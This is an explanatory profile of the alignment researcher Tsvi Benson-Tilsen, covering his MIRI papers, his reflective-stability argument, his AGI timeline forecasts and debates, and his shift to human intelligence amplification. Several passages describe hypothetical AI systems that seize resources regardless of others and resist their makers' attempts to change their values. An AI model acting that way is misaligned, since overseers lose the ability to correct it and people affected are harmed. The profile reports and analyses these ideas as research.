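# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen: from AI alignment research at MIRI to human intelligence amplification

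## Research at MIRI and the case that alignment will not be solved in time

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who spent about seven years on the theory of AI alignment, then left the field to promote genetic technology that would let parents have more intelligent children. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. He worked on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the danger from smarter-than-human AI. MIRI is concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Benson-Tilsen defines as a system that discovers new things for itself and can reshape the world as humanity does. MIRI's researchers expect that such a system would by default have goals nobody chose for it, and that people would not survive if it pursued them.

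Most alignment researchers train and test existing AI models. MIRI instead spent many years on agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, beliefs and goals are. Methods that depend on the details of today's systems may fail on a system far more capable than its makers, who may not get a second try. MIRI therefore looked for principles that would hold for any sufficiently capable reasoner, however it was built. Liron Shapira, who hosts the AI-risk podcast Doom Debates, calls the subject "intelligence dynamics", meaning what to expect of arbitrarily smart agents just because they are smart.

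Benson-Tilsen earned a mathematics degree with honours at the University of Chicago and was on leave from a doctorate in logic and the methodology of science at Berkeley, according to a short Foresight Institute biography. He joined MIRI full time in June 2017, after working with its researchers on the paper "Logical Induction". The notes to his 2025 interviews on Doom Debates list his time there as seven years, while the host, Shapira, says seven and a half, so he probably left between mid-2024 and the end of that year.

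At that time, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and his colleague Nate Soares had come to feel that their own alignment research had failed. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes the institute's turn towards policy and public outreach. No first-hand account of when or why Benson-Tilsen left has surfaced, and the timing alone does not show that he left because of this change. He has, however, explained his opinion of the research in some detail, starting from two papers he helped to write before he joined.

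### Two papers on ideal agents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, gave a mathematical form to an older informal argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would want more resources and more computing power, since these help with nearly every goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled a universe as a set of separate regions. The agent's utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible, is a sum with one term for each region:

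U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The term for a region the agent does not care about is constant, so nothing that happens there changes the total. At each step the agent spends resources on actions in the regions and gets resources back, and it can move resources between regions.

In the model, such an agent leaves a region it is indifferent to alone only if doing so does not lower its score elsewhere. If some course of action there would produce more resources than it used, and the surplus would raise the score in a region the agent does care about, the best strategy is to take the surplus, whatever happens to the inhabitants. An agent that cared only about one island would fell the trees on the next island if it had a use for timber at home, unless the neighbours were strong enough to make the felling use more resources than the timber provided. The mathematics is simple, and the result is hard to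 dispute within the model. Its weak point as a forecast is the premise that a real AI system will behave like a maximiser of a fixed sum, which the paper assumes and does not derive.

"Logical Induction" (Scott Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues, 2016) is the more substantial work and addresses a gap in probability theory. Ordinary probability deals with facts that a reasoner lacks the information to settle, such as the roll of a die. On Doom Debates, Benson-Tilsen illustrated the other kind of ignorance, called logical uncertainty, by asking whether the billionth digit of π is even. The definition of π already fixes the answer, so a perfect reasoner would assign probability 0 or 1, but a person without a computer can only guess and would like the guess to be sensible.

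The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market. For every mathematical sentence there is a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and the share's price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence that day. A separate process gradually proves more theorems, which settle more of the sentences. A trader is any rule for buying and selling that a computer can run in time polynomial in the number of days. Its holdings have a possible value for each assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

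Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices. Each day the program takes a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget, and looks for prices at which their combined trades cannot make money. Each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. Because the traders cannot make money, the probabilities converge, and in the limit they are consistent with one another. The program also learns to give high probability to any series of theorems that an efficient method can list, often long before anyone could prove them individually. If a series looks random to every efficient method, as the decimal digits of π seem to, the program gives each possible digit a probability near one in ten.

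The program is far too slow to use, and the guarantees don't limit how inaccurate its early probabilities may be. The work was valuable to MIRI because it contributed to a theory of minds that think about themselves. As Benson-Tilsen described in the interview, an agent that asks what it will do tomorrow, or whether its own reasoning needs repair, is asking about something too complex for it to compute. It has to guess at facts that its own program already determines. Logical inductors can do a version of this, arriving at accurate beliefs about their own present and future probabilities.

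Benson-Tilsen describes his time at MIRI as having roughly two parts. In the first, he worked on existing research programmes about how a mind that reflects on itself can form beliefs and make decisions. The research aimed to find a description of the mind that would stay true while the mind changed itself, perhaps radically. By his own later account, it did not find one.

### The argument from reflective stability

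A goal or design feature is reflectively stable if it persists when the mind that has it examines and changes itself. In the simplest case, this is easy to achieve. An agent that maximises U might consider changing itself to maximise some other quantity, V. It would judge the change by its effect on U, and a successor that aims at V would normally achieve less U than an equally able successor that aims at U. The agent would therefore keep its goal.

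Benson-Tilsen thinks the alignment field took the wrong lesson from such examples. Writing on the Alignment Forum as TsviBT, in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, he complained by October 2025 that people took reflective stability to be about guarantees or ideal rationality, when he meant something he considers more basic. He argues that a highly capable mind must have a source of knowledge, because it keeps finding out things it did not know. Important knowledge changes the mind deeply by bringing new concepts and new ways of thinking. Such deep change implies that strong goal-pursuits are at work on every part of the mind, and under that pressure no property, architecture or constraint survives unless something makes it survive. Most kinds of thing cannot last under those conditions, so anyone who wants a particular property to last, such as the property that the machine does not kill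 everyone, has to know which kinds can.

One commenter replied that the argument was not clear enough to analyse, especially the steps from knowledge to deep change and from deep change to strong goal-pursuits. The complaint is fair, since the text is a few lines long and defines none of its main terms. A charitable reading of the third step is that someone or something has to direct the rebuilding of a mind's concepts and methods, and will reshape any part that stands in its way. This is plausible for a mind that improves itself on purpose, but less obvious for one that learns a great deal without controlling how it learns.

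Benson-Tilsen explained "deep change" with the example of a Bayesian reasoner, a program that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and adjusts them as data arrive. If such a program ever became highly capable, it would do its real thinking in structures that had developed inside it, and the hypotheses it considered would no longer be the items stored in memory under the label "hypotheses". The architecture therefore only appears to offer a fixed point for a guarantee, because the rule for updating beliefs stays the same as the beliefs change. This program has no goals, but Benson-Tilsen said the same problem would arise with the classical agent, which has a utility function, beliefs about the results of its actions and a rule for choosing the best one. In his words, "the agency you can write down is not the true agency." The same objection applies to a logical inductor, whose prices change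 every day under fixed market rules.

Another participant paraphrased this as a warning that no architecture is certain to last for ever. Benson-Tilsen made a stronger claim, that the visible architecture would probably give way fairly soon, disruptively and comprehensively. His analogy was human culture, which grew out of biology but can't usefully be described as another species. The participant doubted that an extremely capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from scratch. Benson-Tilsen partly conceded this, writing that he had no idea what happens in the limit and guessed that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would eventually become stable in some important senses. His claim was mainly about the features that people now regard as the core.

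That concession narrows the argument to which goals a mind eventually settles on, if it settles, and whether its makers can influence the outcome while it is still changing. Benson-Tilsen grants that some constraints apply to every mind, such as theorems about information and computation, but he finds it hard to turn them into statements about what a mind will do. For example, a mathematician who works out the consequences of what she already knows does something very like gaining information while sitting still with closed eyes, which sounds impossible. He also thinks the constraints on goals are far less well understood than those on probability.

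A researcher in the same discussion proposed understanding agents as hierarchies of smaller agents. Benson-Tilsen suspected this of dodging the problem, as if someone explained a car by saying that each wheel is a little car because it pushes on the road. The researcher accepted much of the objection but argued that any mind has limited energy and that connections use resources, so large systems tend to split into specialised parts that trade with one another. This structure is at least a candidate for something that persists, but a mind could have it with almost any goals. Benson-Tilsen has also had trouble saying where goals reside. In one draft passage he asks where the value is when a person reaches for blueberries, and whether any of it is in the hand. Elsewhere he concedes to a reader that a pair of concepts he had coined for the purpose "don't really work".

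The most practically important reply was that humans could stay in charge. If people control how an AGI updates its goals and beliefs, or if the AGI reliably follows instructions, its values don't need to persist on their own. The commenter who raised this called it a viable approach that much current alignment research assumes without saying so, and thought researchers should state the assumption. He also said that a system that keeps learning may change how it interprets its instructions, for example by deciding that "human" includes some artificial minds.

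MIRI has long worked on this idea under the name corrigibility. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, the institute proposed in 2014 that researchers look for ways to build capable AI that would reliably help its programmers correct it. The obstacle is the calculation about U and V. An agent that protects its goal against its own later changes of mind has the same reason to protect it against its makers, so the property that would preserve a good goal also preserves a mistaken one. Benson-Tilsen said on Doom Debates that when people try to correct the AI, it does not want them to alter its core values. The episode lists corrigibility together with reflective stability as a combination with no known solution. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt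 that AI companies could make a system whose corrigibility would survive the transition to superintelligence. A solution may still exist, and a system could be corrigible enough for long enough to be useful, but anyone who relies on humans staying in charge faces a problem that is among the oldest MIRI has left open.

### Evidence from present models

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, takes almost the opposite view, though he was not answering Benson-Tilsen. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, an October 2023 debate re-released in March 2026, Pope told Shapira that alignment had probably been "basically solved" for a couple of years. He credited both training models to imitate human examples and using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. He allowed that some unknown fact about machine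 learning could still make the problem very hard.

Pope compared alignment methods to car suspension. A 1960s suspension would not suit a modern high-performance car, but engineers of the 1960s knew how to build suspensions and could be expected to keep up as cars improved. He thought alignment methods had likewise kept pace with capabilities, and that GPT-4 was clearly better aligned than its predecessors. Shapira objected that feedback works only while people can judge what they are rating. A rater asked to approve a DNA sequence whose effects nobody understands may approve a plague. Pope answered that a model's abilities stay close to the data it learned from. If a model becomes good at writing moving poetry, some of its data must have separated moving poems from dull ones in terms people can interpret, and people can use the same data to steer it. He did not expect abilities to extend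 far beyond the areas where people can give feedback.

If Pope's answer is right, Benson-Tilsen's argument fails at its first step, because a system whose knowledge comes from human data has no inner source of knowledge to transform it, and so no self-driven change that its values would have to survive. Benson-Tilsen agrees with much of this as a description of current AI. He thinks today's models got most of their abilities by copying what human intelligence had already produced, so he does not count them as AGI. But Pope expected the systems that people will call superintelligent to be of the same general kind, and thought current techniques would work on them well enough to avoid human extinction. Benson-Tilsen expects a different kind of mind, and thinks success with today's models is a poor guide to it.

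The progress Pope pointed to concerns models that developers alter and then observe in new circumstances. Benson-Tilsen asks what remains of a model's values after the model has remade its own concepts and methods, perhaps many times. A disposition that fails in new circumstances is unlikely to survive those changes, so good behavior in new circumstances is necessary for a model's values to last. It is not sufficient, so the improvement Pope saw in GPT-4 leaves Benson-Tilsen's question open. A more direct test would follow systems that keep learning in use, or that help design their successors, and check over many rounds whether the early training still governs their behavior.

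If no success with present models can count against Benson-Tilsen's argument, then the argument depends entirely on its steps, and readers found two of them obscure.

### Too hard for the time available

In the second of his three interviews on Doom Debates, which appeared on 31 October 2025, Benson-Tilsen told Shapira that "we are basically at 0%" on theories of alignment. He added that he did not follow all current work and could not speak with full authority. He said this was partly because the fundamental problems are strange and slippery and there is no accepted framework for attacking them, which makes it difficult for several researchers to work on the same thing productively. He also said that money for such open-ended research is scarce.

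Most of Benson-Tilsen's argument concerns the difficulty of alignment itself. He holds that minds, especially superhuman ones, are the most complex things in existence, and that making one do something as specific as turning out well for humanity is unlike any challenge people have faced. He asks how hard it would have been for the ancient Greeks to reach the moon, and then how hard if they had only fifteen years. He argues that putting a mind into an unnatural but stable state would require understanding values, creativity and self-modification, and he sees no reason to think this would be easier than the Greeks' task. He thinks progress depends on rare and careful insight, which more funding does not produce. He therefore does not consider a rapid solution to alignment a realistic way out, even though he expects AGI later than many of his colleagues do.

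The comparison depends on how much of the basic science is missing. The Greeks had no theory of gravitation or chemistry of fuels, and no amount of effort would have made up for that in fifteen years, whereas the Apollo engineers had both and reached the moon in under a decade. *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment*, an essay from early 2026, compares problems by person-years of effort and ranks AI safety above the development of the steam engine and probably below Apollo, with perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the work done. It attributes much of the improved outlook to the properties of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and finds that certain older worries do not apply to them. Both 0 and 20 per cent are estimates, since nobody knows the size of the whole task. But the essay also concludes that alignment is not on course to be finished in time, so one can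 reject Benson-Tilsen's estimate of the difficulty and still share his worry about the schedule.

Others have grown more hopeful. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, until recently directed a British government programme that sought mathematical guarantees of AI safety, a project close in spirit to MIRI's. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained why he had lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5 per cent. Someone could hold that estimate without believing that anyone has a theory of alignment.

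A commenter suggested to Benson-Tilsen that a runaway improvement in AI might begin with systems short of full AGI, which would do alignment research along the way, and that better methods of controlling them would allow more time for it. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would be the one real crux, because controlling weaker systems matters to human survival only if it helps to prevent an uncontrolled stronger one. His pessimism about the schedule is reasonable if the missing insight has to come from human minds, but the comparison with the Greeks is much weaker if machines can supply that insight while people are still able to check their work.

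## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to take decades, while many people who share his pessimism about alignment expect it within about ten years. He has given rough numerical estimates several times since 2023.

### The numbers

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, and a further 40 to 45 per cent chance in the 45 or so years after that. His median estimate for its arrival was around 2075, with a long tail after that because civilisation might collapse or AGI might be extremely hard to make. He offered these figures reluctantly, calling them "butt-numbers", and wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would require. He also disliked that a single probability combines questions he had thought about with others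 he had not, such as how many people will be doing original AI research in 15 years.

The forecast covers only AGI in his strict sense. He noted that a narrower system could also threaten everyone, such as one that only searched for ways to build things atom by atom. His low probability of AGI in the near future therefore doesn't imply an equally low probability of disaster from AI.

His later estimates are close to his first ones. In a discussion some time after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at roughly 20 per cent. In July 2025 he gave a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance by the end of 2030, somewhat lower than his 2023 range would imply if spread evenly. In April 2026 the magazine Mother Jones (2026) reported that he put the chance at around 20 per cent by 2050.

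A simple interpolation shows how well that last figure fits the forecast of 2023. Suppose the first period ends in 2035, and the 40 to 45 per cent spreads evenly over the next 45 years. The probability of AGI by 2050 is then

- at the low end, 3 + 15 × (40/45) ≈ 16 per cent;
- at the high end, 10 + 15 × (45/45) = 25 per cent.

The figure in Mother Jones is in the middle of this range. The same calculation for 2045 gives 12 to 20 per cent, so his estimate for that year was at the top of that range. His forecast had hardly changed in three years of fast progress in AI, because of how he interprets that progress.

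### The missing ideas

Benson-Tilsen holds what he calls the "conceptual AGI" view, that people will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. His examples include universal computation, search, probability distributions and gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network little by little to reduce its errors. Such ideas come from a few exceptional thinkers, and many depend on earlier ideas. Separately, he believes, though "not super strongly", that humanity does not yet have enough of them.

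He suggested modelling the date with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long a given number of events take to occur at a steady average rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one important insight arrives per decade on average. If AGI needs only one more, the chance of reaching it within ten years is 63 per cent. If it needs three, the chance is 8 per cent, and if it needs five, less than half of one per cent. Since nobody knows how many are needed, the forecaster averages over the possibilities, then adjusts for how many people will be doing original research. The model shows why he gives a small but real probability to an early date, but its results depend heavily on two quantities that he says he can barely estimate.

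In 2023, Benson-Tilsen called the existence of LLMs scary and thought it should somewhat shorten people's timelines. But he also gave reasons to doubt that LLMs show that few insights are missing. He thought that an LLM's concepts are mostly "in the data" and don't grow or change to suit a new situation, as a person's would. When a person talks sensibly about an abstract piece of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person would recognise the same structure elsewhere and could modify it. He argued that this inference fails for LLMs because their training favours short tasks with clear scores and plenty of examples. In his view, people who find an LLM surprisingly capable should conclude partly that the tasks needed less general intelligence than they had supposed.

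This view also underlies his replies to several arguments for an early date. Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, had pointed out that developers are increasing computing power far faster than in most of AI's history, and so are moving quickly through the range of amounts that AGI might need. Benson-Tilsen said this reasoning holds only if every necessary input is growing. He argued that the supply of original thinkers is growing only a little, that many newcomers work on variations of the same ideas, and that extra people can barely speed up a series of discoveries when each depends on the one before.

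Shulman also argued that with enough computing power people could simulate evolution until it produced an intelligent mind. Benson-Tilsen broadly agreed, but expected early attempts to produce almost nothing, because a simulation simple enough to run would probably omit something natural evolution relied on. Finding out what to keep would take new ideas.

Others told Benson-Tilsen that no obstacles to AGI remained and that it could arrive at any time. He replied that bridges do not hold weight merely because nothing stops them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AGI early, offered animal breeding as a counterexample, since breeders succeed without knowing how their animals work. Benson-Tilsen answered that breeders select from genomes that evolution has already refined, and that AI developers have no comparable stock of mental machinery to select from. His answer is weaker if the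 writings of billions of people contain enough traces of such machinery for training to recover it. He doubts that they do, because mathematicians publish their results and leave out nearly all the failed attempts and small habits of thought that led to them.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that exploit computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a particular task. Some people conclude that only computing power matters, but Benson-Tilsen pointed out that someone still has to invent the general methods. He is right, but we can't infer from this how many methods remain to be invented.

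### The exchange with Abram Demski

Benson-Tilsen debated these views with the alignment researcher Abram Demski in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a long written exchange published in July 2025. He reported at the start that Demski put the probability of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at about 50 per cent, and later argued against a figure of 60 per cent by 2030. Demski admitted that he tended to expect it within single-digit years after talking to Kokotajlo, but to think it would take decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen.

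Demski began by observing that successive models had progressed from writing like a schoolchild to writing like a graduate student, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because people wrote the training data. Demski agreed that this refuted the argument as he had put it.

Demski then discussed changes in training. A model that only imitates text can do roughly what people can write down. With ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit towards whatever people can recognise as good. In September 2024 it introduced reasoning models, which are trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. This moves the limit to whatever anyone can test. Demski expected AI companies to find more changes of this size, and to find them faster as AI took over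 the routine parts of research.

He also cited the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a person learns from. Entrants' models matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Demski concluded that LLMs need so much data mainly because companies have had no reason to use less, and that a better-funded effort might reach GPT-4's level. Benson-Tilsen concluded only that the models trained on little data were much worse than current ones. When another participant made the same extrapolation as Demski, Benson-Tilsen asked whether it rested on hypothetical evidence. Still, the result counts against the idea that this type of network cannot learn language from the amount of text a person learns from.

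A participant, Mateusz Bagiński, compared fixing LLMs' faults to whack-a-mole, with new faults appearing as fast as researchers fix old ones. Demski accepted the comparison but thought it supported his side. He argued that in AI safety the first fault nobody catches may kill everyone, whereas researchers trying to make systems more capable can keep failing and trying again. Bagiński replied that unlimited retries only mean researchers will succeed eventually, while Demski's claim was about the year 2030.

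The two men disagreed about creativity. Benson-Tilsen distinguished copying an idea from coming up with it independently, even if somebody else had it earlier. He said a small child works out largely unaided what a chair is and then attaches the word to the concept, while an LLM mostly takes over concepts that people have already formed. Demski agreed that LLMs did badly on new problems. They explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, very well to him but made basic mistakes when he asked for something outside the textbooks. Still, he thought they had a little creativity and would acquire more. He cited an experiment in which models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unidentified function could sometimes write out its code. Benson-Tilsen thought the models were attaching a label to a concept they already had. Demski worried that "creative" would come to mean whatever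 AI had not done yet.

Demski also thought that an uncreative AI might be enough. If it could carry out in a few weeks a professor's plan that would occupy graduate students for 30 years, researchers could quickly try every idea already in the literature and combine the ones that worked. Benson-Tilsen doubted that such help would more than double the pace of the research that leads to AGI. He wrote that most people never have an idea of the kind needed, while a great genius has several. He put the chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4 per cent, but said that even a tiny fraction of that chance would be reason enough to ban the work.

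By the end, Demski's estimate was about 30 per cent, still at least thirty times Benson-Tilsen's. He had changed it because of his own conclusion that either scaling alone or one or two more big changes in training would have to suffice before money for ever-larger training runs became scarce around 2028. Benson-Tilsen never gave a strong reason to think that the missing ideas are both numerous and hard. He argued that a piece of silicon does not contain the ideas behind general intelligence by default, so AGI is probably a long way off unless there is good evidence that people already have most of them. Demski objected that the same reasoning would place the first bridge far in the future even while engineers were building it. An open-minded person who accepted Benson-Tilsen's premises would spread their forecast over a wide range of dates. Putting only 1 per cent on the next five years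 takes some further confidence.

In 2026 Benson-Tilsen restated his case in a more modest form, against anyone who is more than about 80 per cent sure of AGI within 15 years. He thinks their confidence comes from the rapid rise in capabilities and from the use of AI in AI research. He again attributes most of the rise to copying human knowledge, with contributions from reinforcement learning, better software around the models and the ordinary advantages of computers, such as speed. He expects AI to speed up coding far more than the research work that matters most. He had earlier illustrated this with a program that spends half its time on one step and a quarter on each of two others. Cutting the first step to almost nothing doubles the program's speed, but speeding up that step further has almost no effect. The comparison holds only if research includes steps that AI cannot speed up.

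### Signs that would surprise him

Benson-Tilsen dislikes requests for a decisive test. People constantly judge whether someone understands a subject, he says, without criteria precise enough to settle a bet, and a model might satisfy the wording of a test in a way that misses its purpose. The complaint is reasonable, but without tests nobody could tell whether his explanation of LLMs was failing. Under questioning in the comments on his 2023 essay he named three things, and in July 2025 he repeated them as things LLMs probably would not do in the next few years:

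- come up, without help, with many mathematical concepts about as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians;
- do insightful science without help;
- perform as well as current LLMs after training on 300 times less data.

He had first guessed 1,000 or more before lowering the number to 300, and in the exchange with Demski he wondered whether he should have stayed at 1,000 or 3,000. His underlying prediction was that a model could not match the best LLMs after training on ten times as many books as a well-read person finishes by the age of 40. He excluded small models that learn from the internal activity of a large one, because the large model has already used the data. When someone later mentioned a twentyfold saving, he was not very surprised, because he considered much of the usual training text worthless.

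A researcher named Hänni suggested another test, which was whether an AI that had seen no human mathematics could prove Cantor's theorem from the axioms of set theory alone. The theorem states that a set always has more subsets than members. To prove it, suppose that someone has paired every member x with a subset f(x), and let D be the set of all members that do not belong to their own subset. If D were paired with some member d, then d would belong to D exactly when it did not. This is impossible, so every such pairing misses a subset. The proof takes only a few lines once someone has thought of D, so it is a good test of whether an AI can form a concept. Benson-Tilsen was less confident about this test than about the others, but in July 2025 he gave passing it as an example of something that would "really shorten" his timelines.

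The subject came up again on 7 November 2025 in *Is AGI Really Decades Away?*, the last of Benson-Tilsen's three interviews with Shapira. They discussed the least impressive task that AI would be unable to do within two years, by November 2027. The proposed task was proving Cantor's theorem from scratch. Shapira wanted clear criteria, suggested that Benson-Tilsen might be setting the bar too high, and asked whether progress on benchmarks would make him expect AGI sooner.

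Well before the mathematical results of 2026, Benson-Tilsen had added the caveat that he expected AI to do very impressive things on problems, or parts of problems, that are highly "algebraic", meaning roughly that one can solve them by working through existing concepts. He found it much harder to imagine an AI inventing many concepts to make sense of its material and then building further concepts on those. He said he might misjudge how algebraic any particular problem was, and based his prediction on the difficulty of doing "all of a wide variety of problems".

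In 2026 a reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether he had changed his mind now that AI was solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He answered that his mind had changed very little, though he had not studied the results. He said that proving something new is a broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians then find interesting. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts from LLMs' reasoning and using them in further theory.

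### The results of 2026

Much harder problems were solved in the following months. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, according to Live Science (September 2026) in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximate solutions than the standard ones is as hard as the hardest problems in a large and well-studied class. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

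These results put the first of his signs in doubt. The construction for the Unique Games Conjecture is the best candidate for a concept that an AI originated, because an expert in the field did not recognise it as a variation on earlier work. The Navier–Stokes case is less clear, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. Benson-Tilsen could also reply that he asked for many concepts, and that a construction that settles a question people had already posed is not yet a concept that others build on. Mathematicians have had only weeks to find out what else the construction can be used for.

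The caveat about algebraic problems defends his prediction less well now than it did at the time of the Erdős problems. His prediction depended on variety, and AI has now succeeded in quite different fields. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (August 2026), the theorist Henry Yuen reacted to an earlier batch of OpenAI's results. He listed new lower bounds on the size of circuits, a simple example of a non-sofic group (a group that finite permutations cannot approximate) and a problem he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. All of these problems can still be called fundamentally algebraic, but only if the word is stretched to include most of what mathematicians do when they prove theorems. The sign is arguably met for the quality of the ideas, but not for their number or their use by others.

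AI systems also arguably meet the criterion of doing insightful science without help. If mathematics counts as science, the long unaided runs of OpenAI's agents are strong evidence. In biology, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists use to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it essentially the same finding as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He also thought that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In early October nobody yet knew what the system does, so this example is better evidence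 of capable search than of insight.

The other two signs have not appeared. No one is known to have matched a leading LLM with 300 times less data in the way Benson-Tilsen meant. The LLMs behind the recent proofs learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, so their successes do not show whether an AI could find Cantor's argument without it.

Benson-Tilsen has made no known public statement about the results since September 2026. The first period of his dated forecast ends between 2033 and 2038, and a probability of 3 to 10 per cent would be compatible with AGI arriving by then. But he said in July 2025 that new and interesting concepts from LLMs would substantially shorten his timelines. If he accepts the Unique Games construction as such a concept, he should now expect AGI sooner than he did in April.

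Other forecasters have had to make that adjustment. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all underestimated it. The following month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded a conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Mother Jones had reported that Benson-Tilsen gave the same probability for AGI by 2050, although the two events are not quite the same.

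Patel's own position is more awkward for Benson-Tilsen. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel still holds that the models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. Someone can therefore accept much of Benson-Tilsen's diagnosis of LLMs and still reject his dates because they expect AI to help find whatever is missing.

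## The argument for amplifying human intelligence

*Singularity crisis ahead?* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026) reports that after seven years at MIRI, Benson-Tilsen concluded that he was not smart enough to work out how to stop AI from destroying humanity, and he doesn't think anybody else is either. The remedy he chose is human intelligence amplification (HIA), meaning any technology that makes people much better at solving hard problems. He mostly promotes reprogenetics, the genetic and reproductive technology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. This remedy takes decades, but it may arrive in time if AGI is still decades away.

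He had been writing about human intelligence amplification (HIA) for about two years before he left MIRI. In a 2022 blog post, *The benefit of intervening sooner*, he estimated the value of starting a plan against AGI some years earlier, using as his worked example a plan to amplify people's intelligence so that they could solve alignment. A year later, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he named human intelligence enhancement as one of two key interventions beyond the standard ones. The other was to understand AI researchers so deeply that they would listen when someone confronted them about the danger. His survey of techniques, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, dates from 2024, the year he probably left. Only *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) and *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) clearly came afterwards. They discuss whether HIA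 would lower or raise the existential risk from AGI.

Leaving MIRI therefore changed his work more than his beliefs. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics to help, he wrote that he regretted not working on human intelligence amplification a decade earlier, "rather than bashing my head against the AGI alignment problem." A decade before the *FAQ*, he was writing his papers on logical induction and convergent goals.

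### Insight, and time to use it

Benson-Tilsen argues for human intelligence amplification (HIA) because he thinks alignment research lacks insight more than money. After working on alignment for about a decade, he told a critic of his Effective Altruism Forum post *New cause area* (2026) that more resources basically do not help at the moment. He thinks people with much greater ability might solve the problem. If it was still too hard for them, they might find a way to keep a ban on AGI in force for longer, or amplify the next generation's intelligence further.

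For this plan to work, extra intelligence must help safety more than it helps the people making AGI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that someone who only wants to build AGI can fail many times and learn from each failure, while someone who wants to build it safely gets one attempt. Building it safely depends more on working things out in advance, so extra intelligence should help more with that. Demski had used the same asymmetry in his debate with Benson-Tilsen to argue that AGI would come soon.

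It has become less clear how much intelligence the plan requires. In 2024 Benson-Tilsen wanted to create many people with an IQ of 205, which is seven standard deviations (of 15 points each) above the average of 100 and occurs in about one person in a trillion. He thought the present population could not solve the philosophical problems of AGI in the time available. By 2026 his goal was for parents to be able to safely have a child with an expected IQ of about 175, which he equated roughly with one person in a million. At that rate, several thousand such people are already alive, so the plan now amounts to having many more of them.

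A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, a figure others thought too high. He said that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, citing the mathematician Terence Tao as an example, and concluded that intelligence may do little to improve strategic judgement. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question. He was still thinking about it, but expected to conclude that HIA was valuable and that children born through HIA would also need good surroundings and perhaps help with other traits. He hopes that if enough people use HIA, some of the children will happen to be wise as well.

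Benson-Tilsen regards halting AGI development as the top priority. In *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies*, the first of his Doom Debates interviews (25 October 2025), he argued that AGI work should carry the same stigma as gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Shapira described the genetic plan as one of the few viable solutions to alignment.

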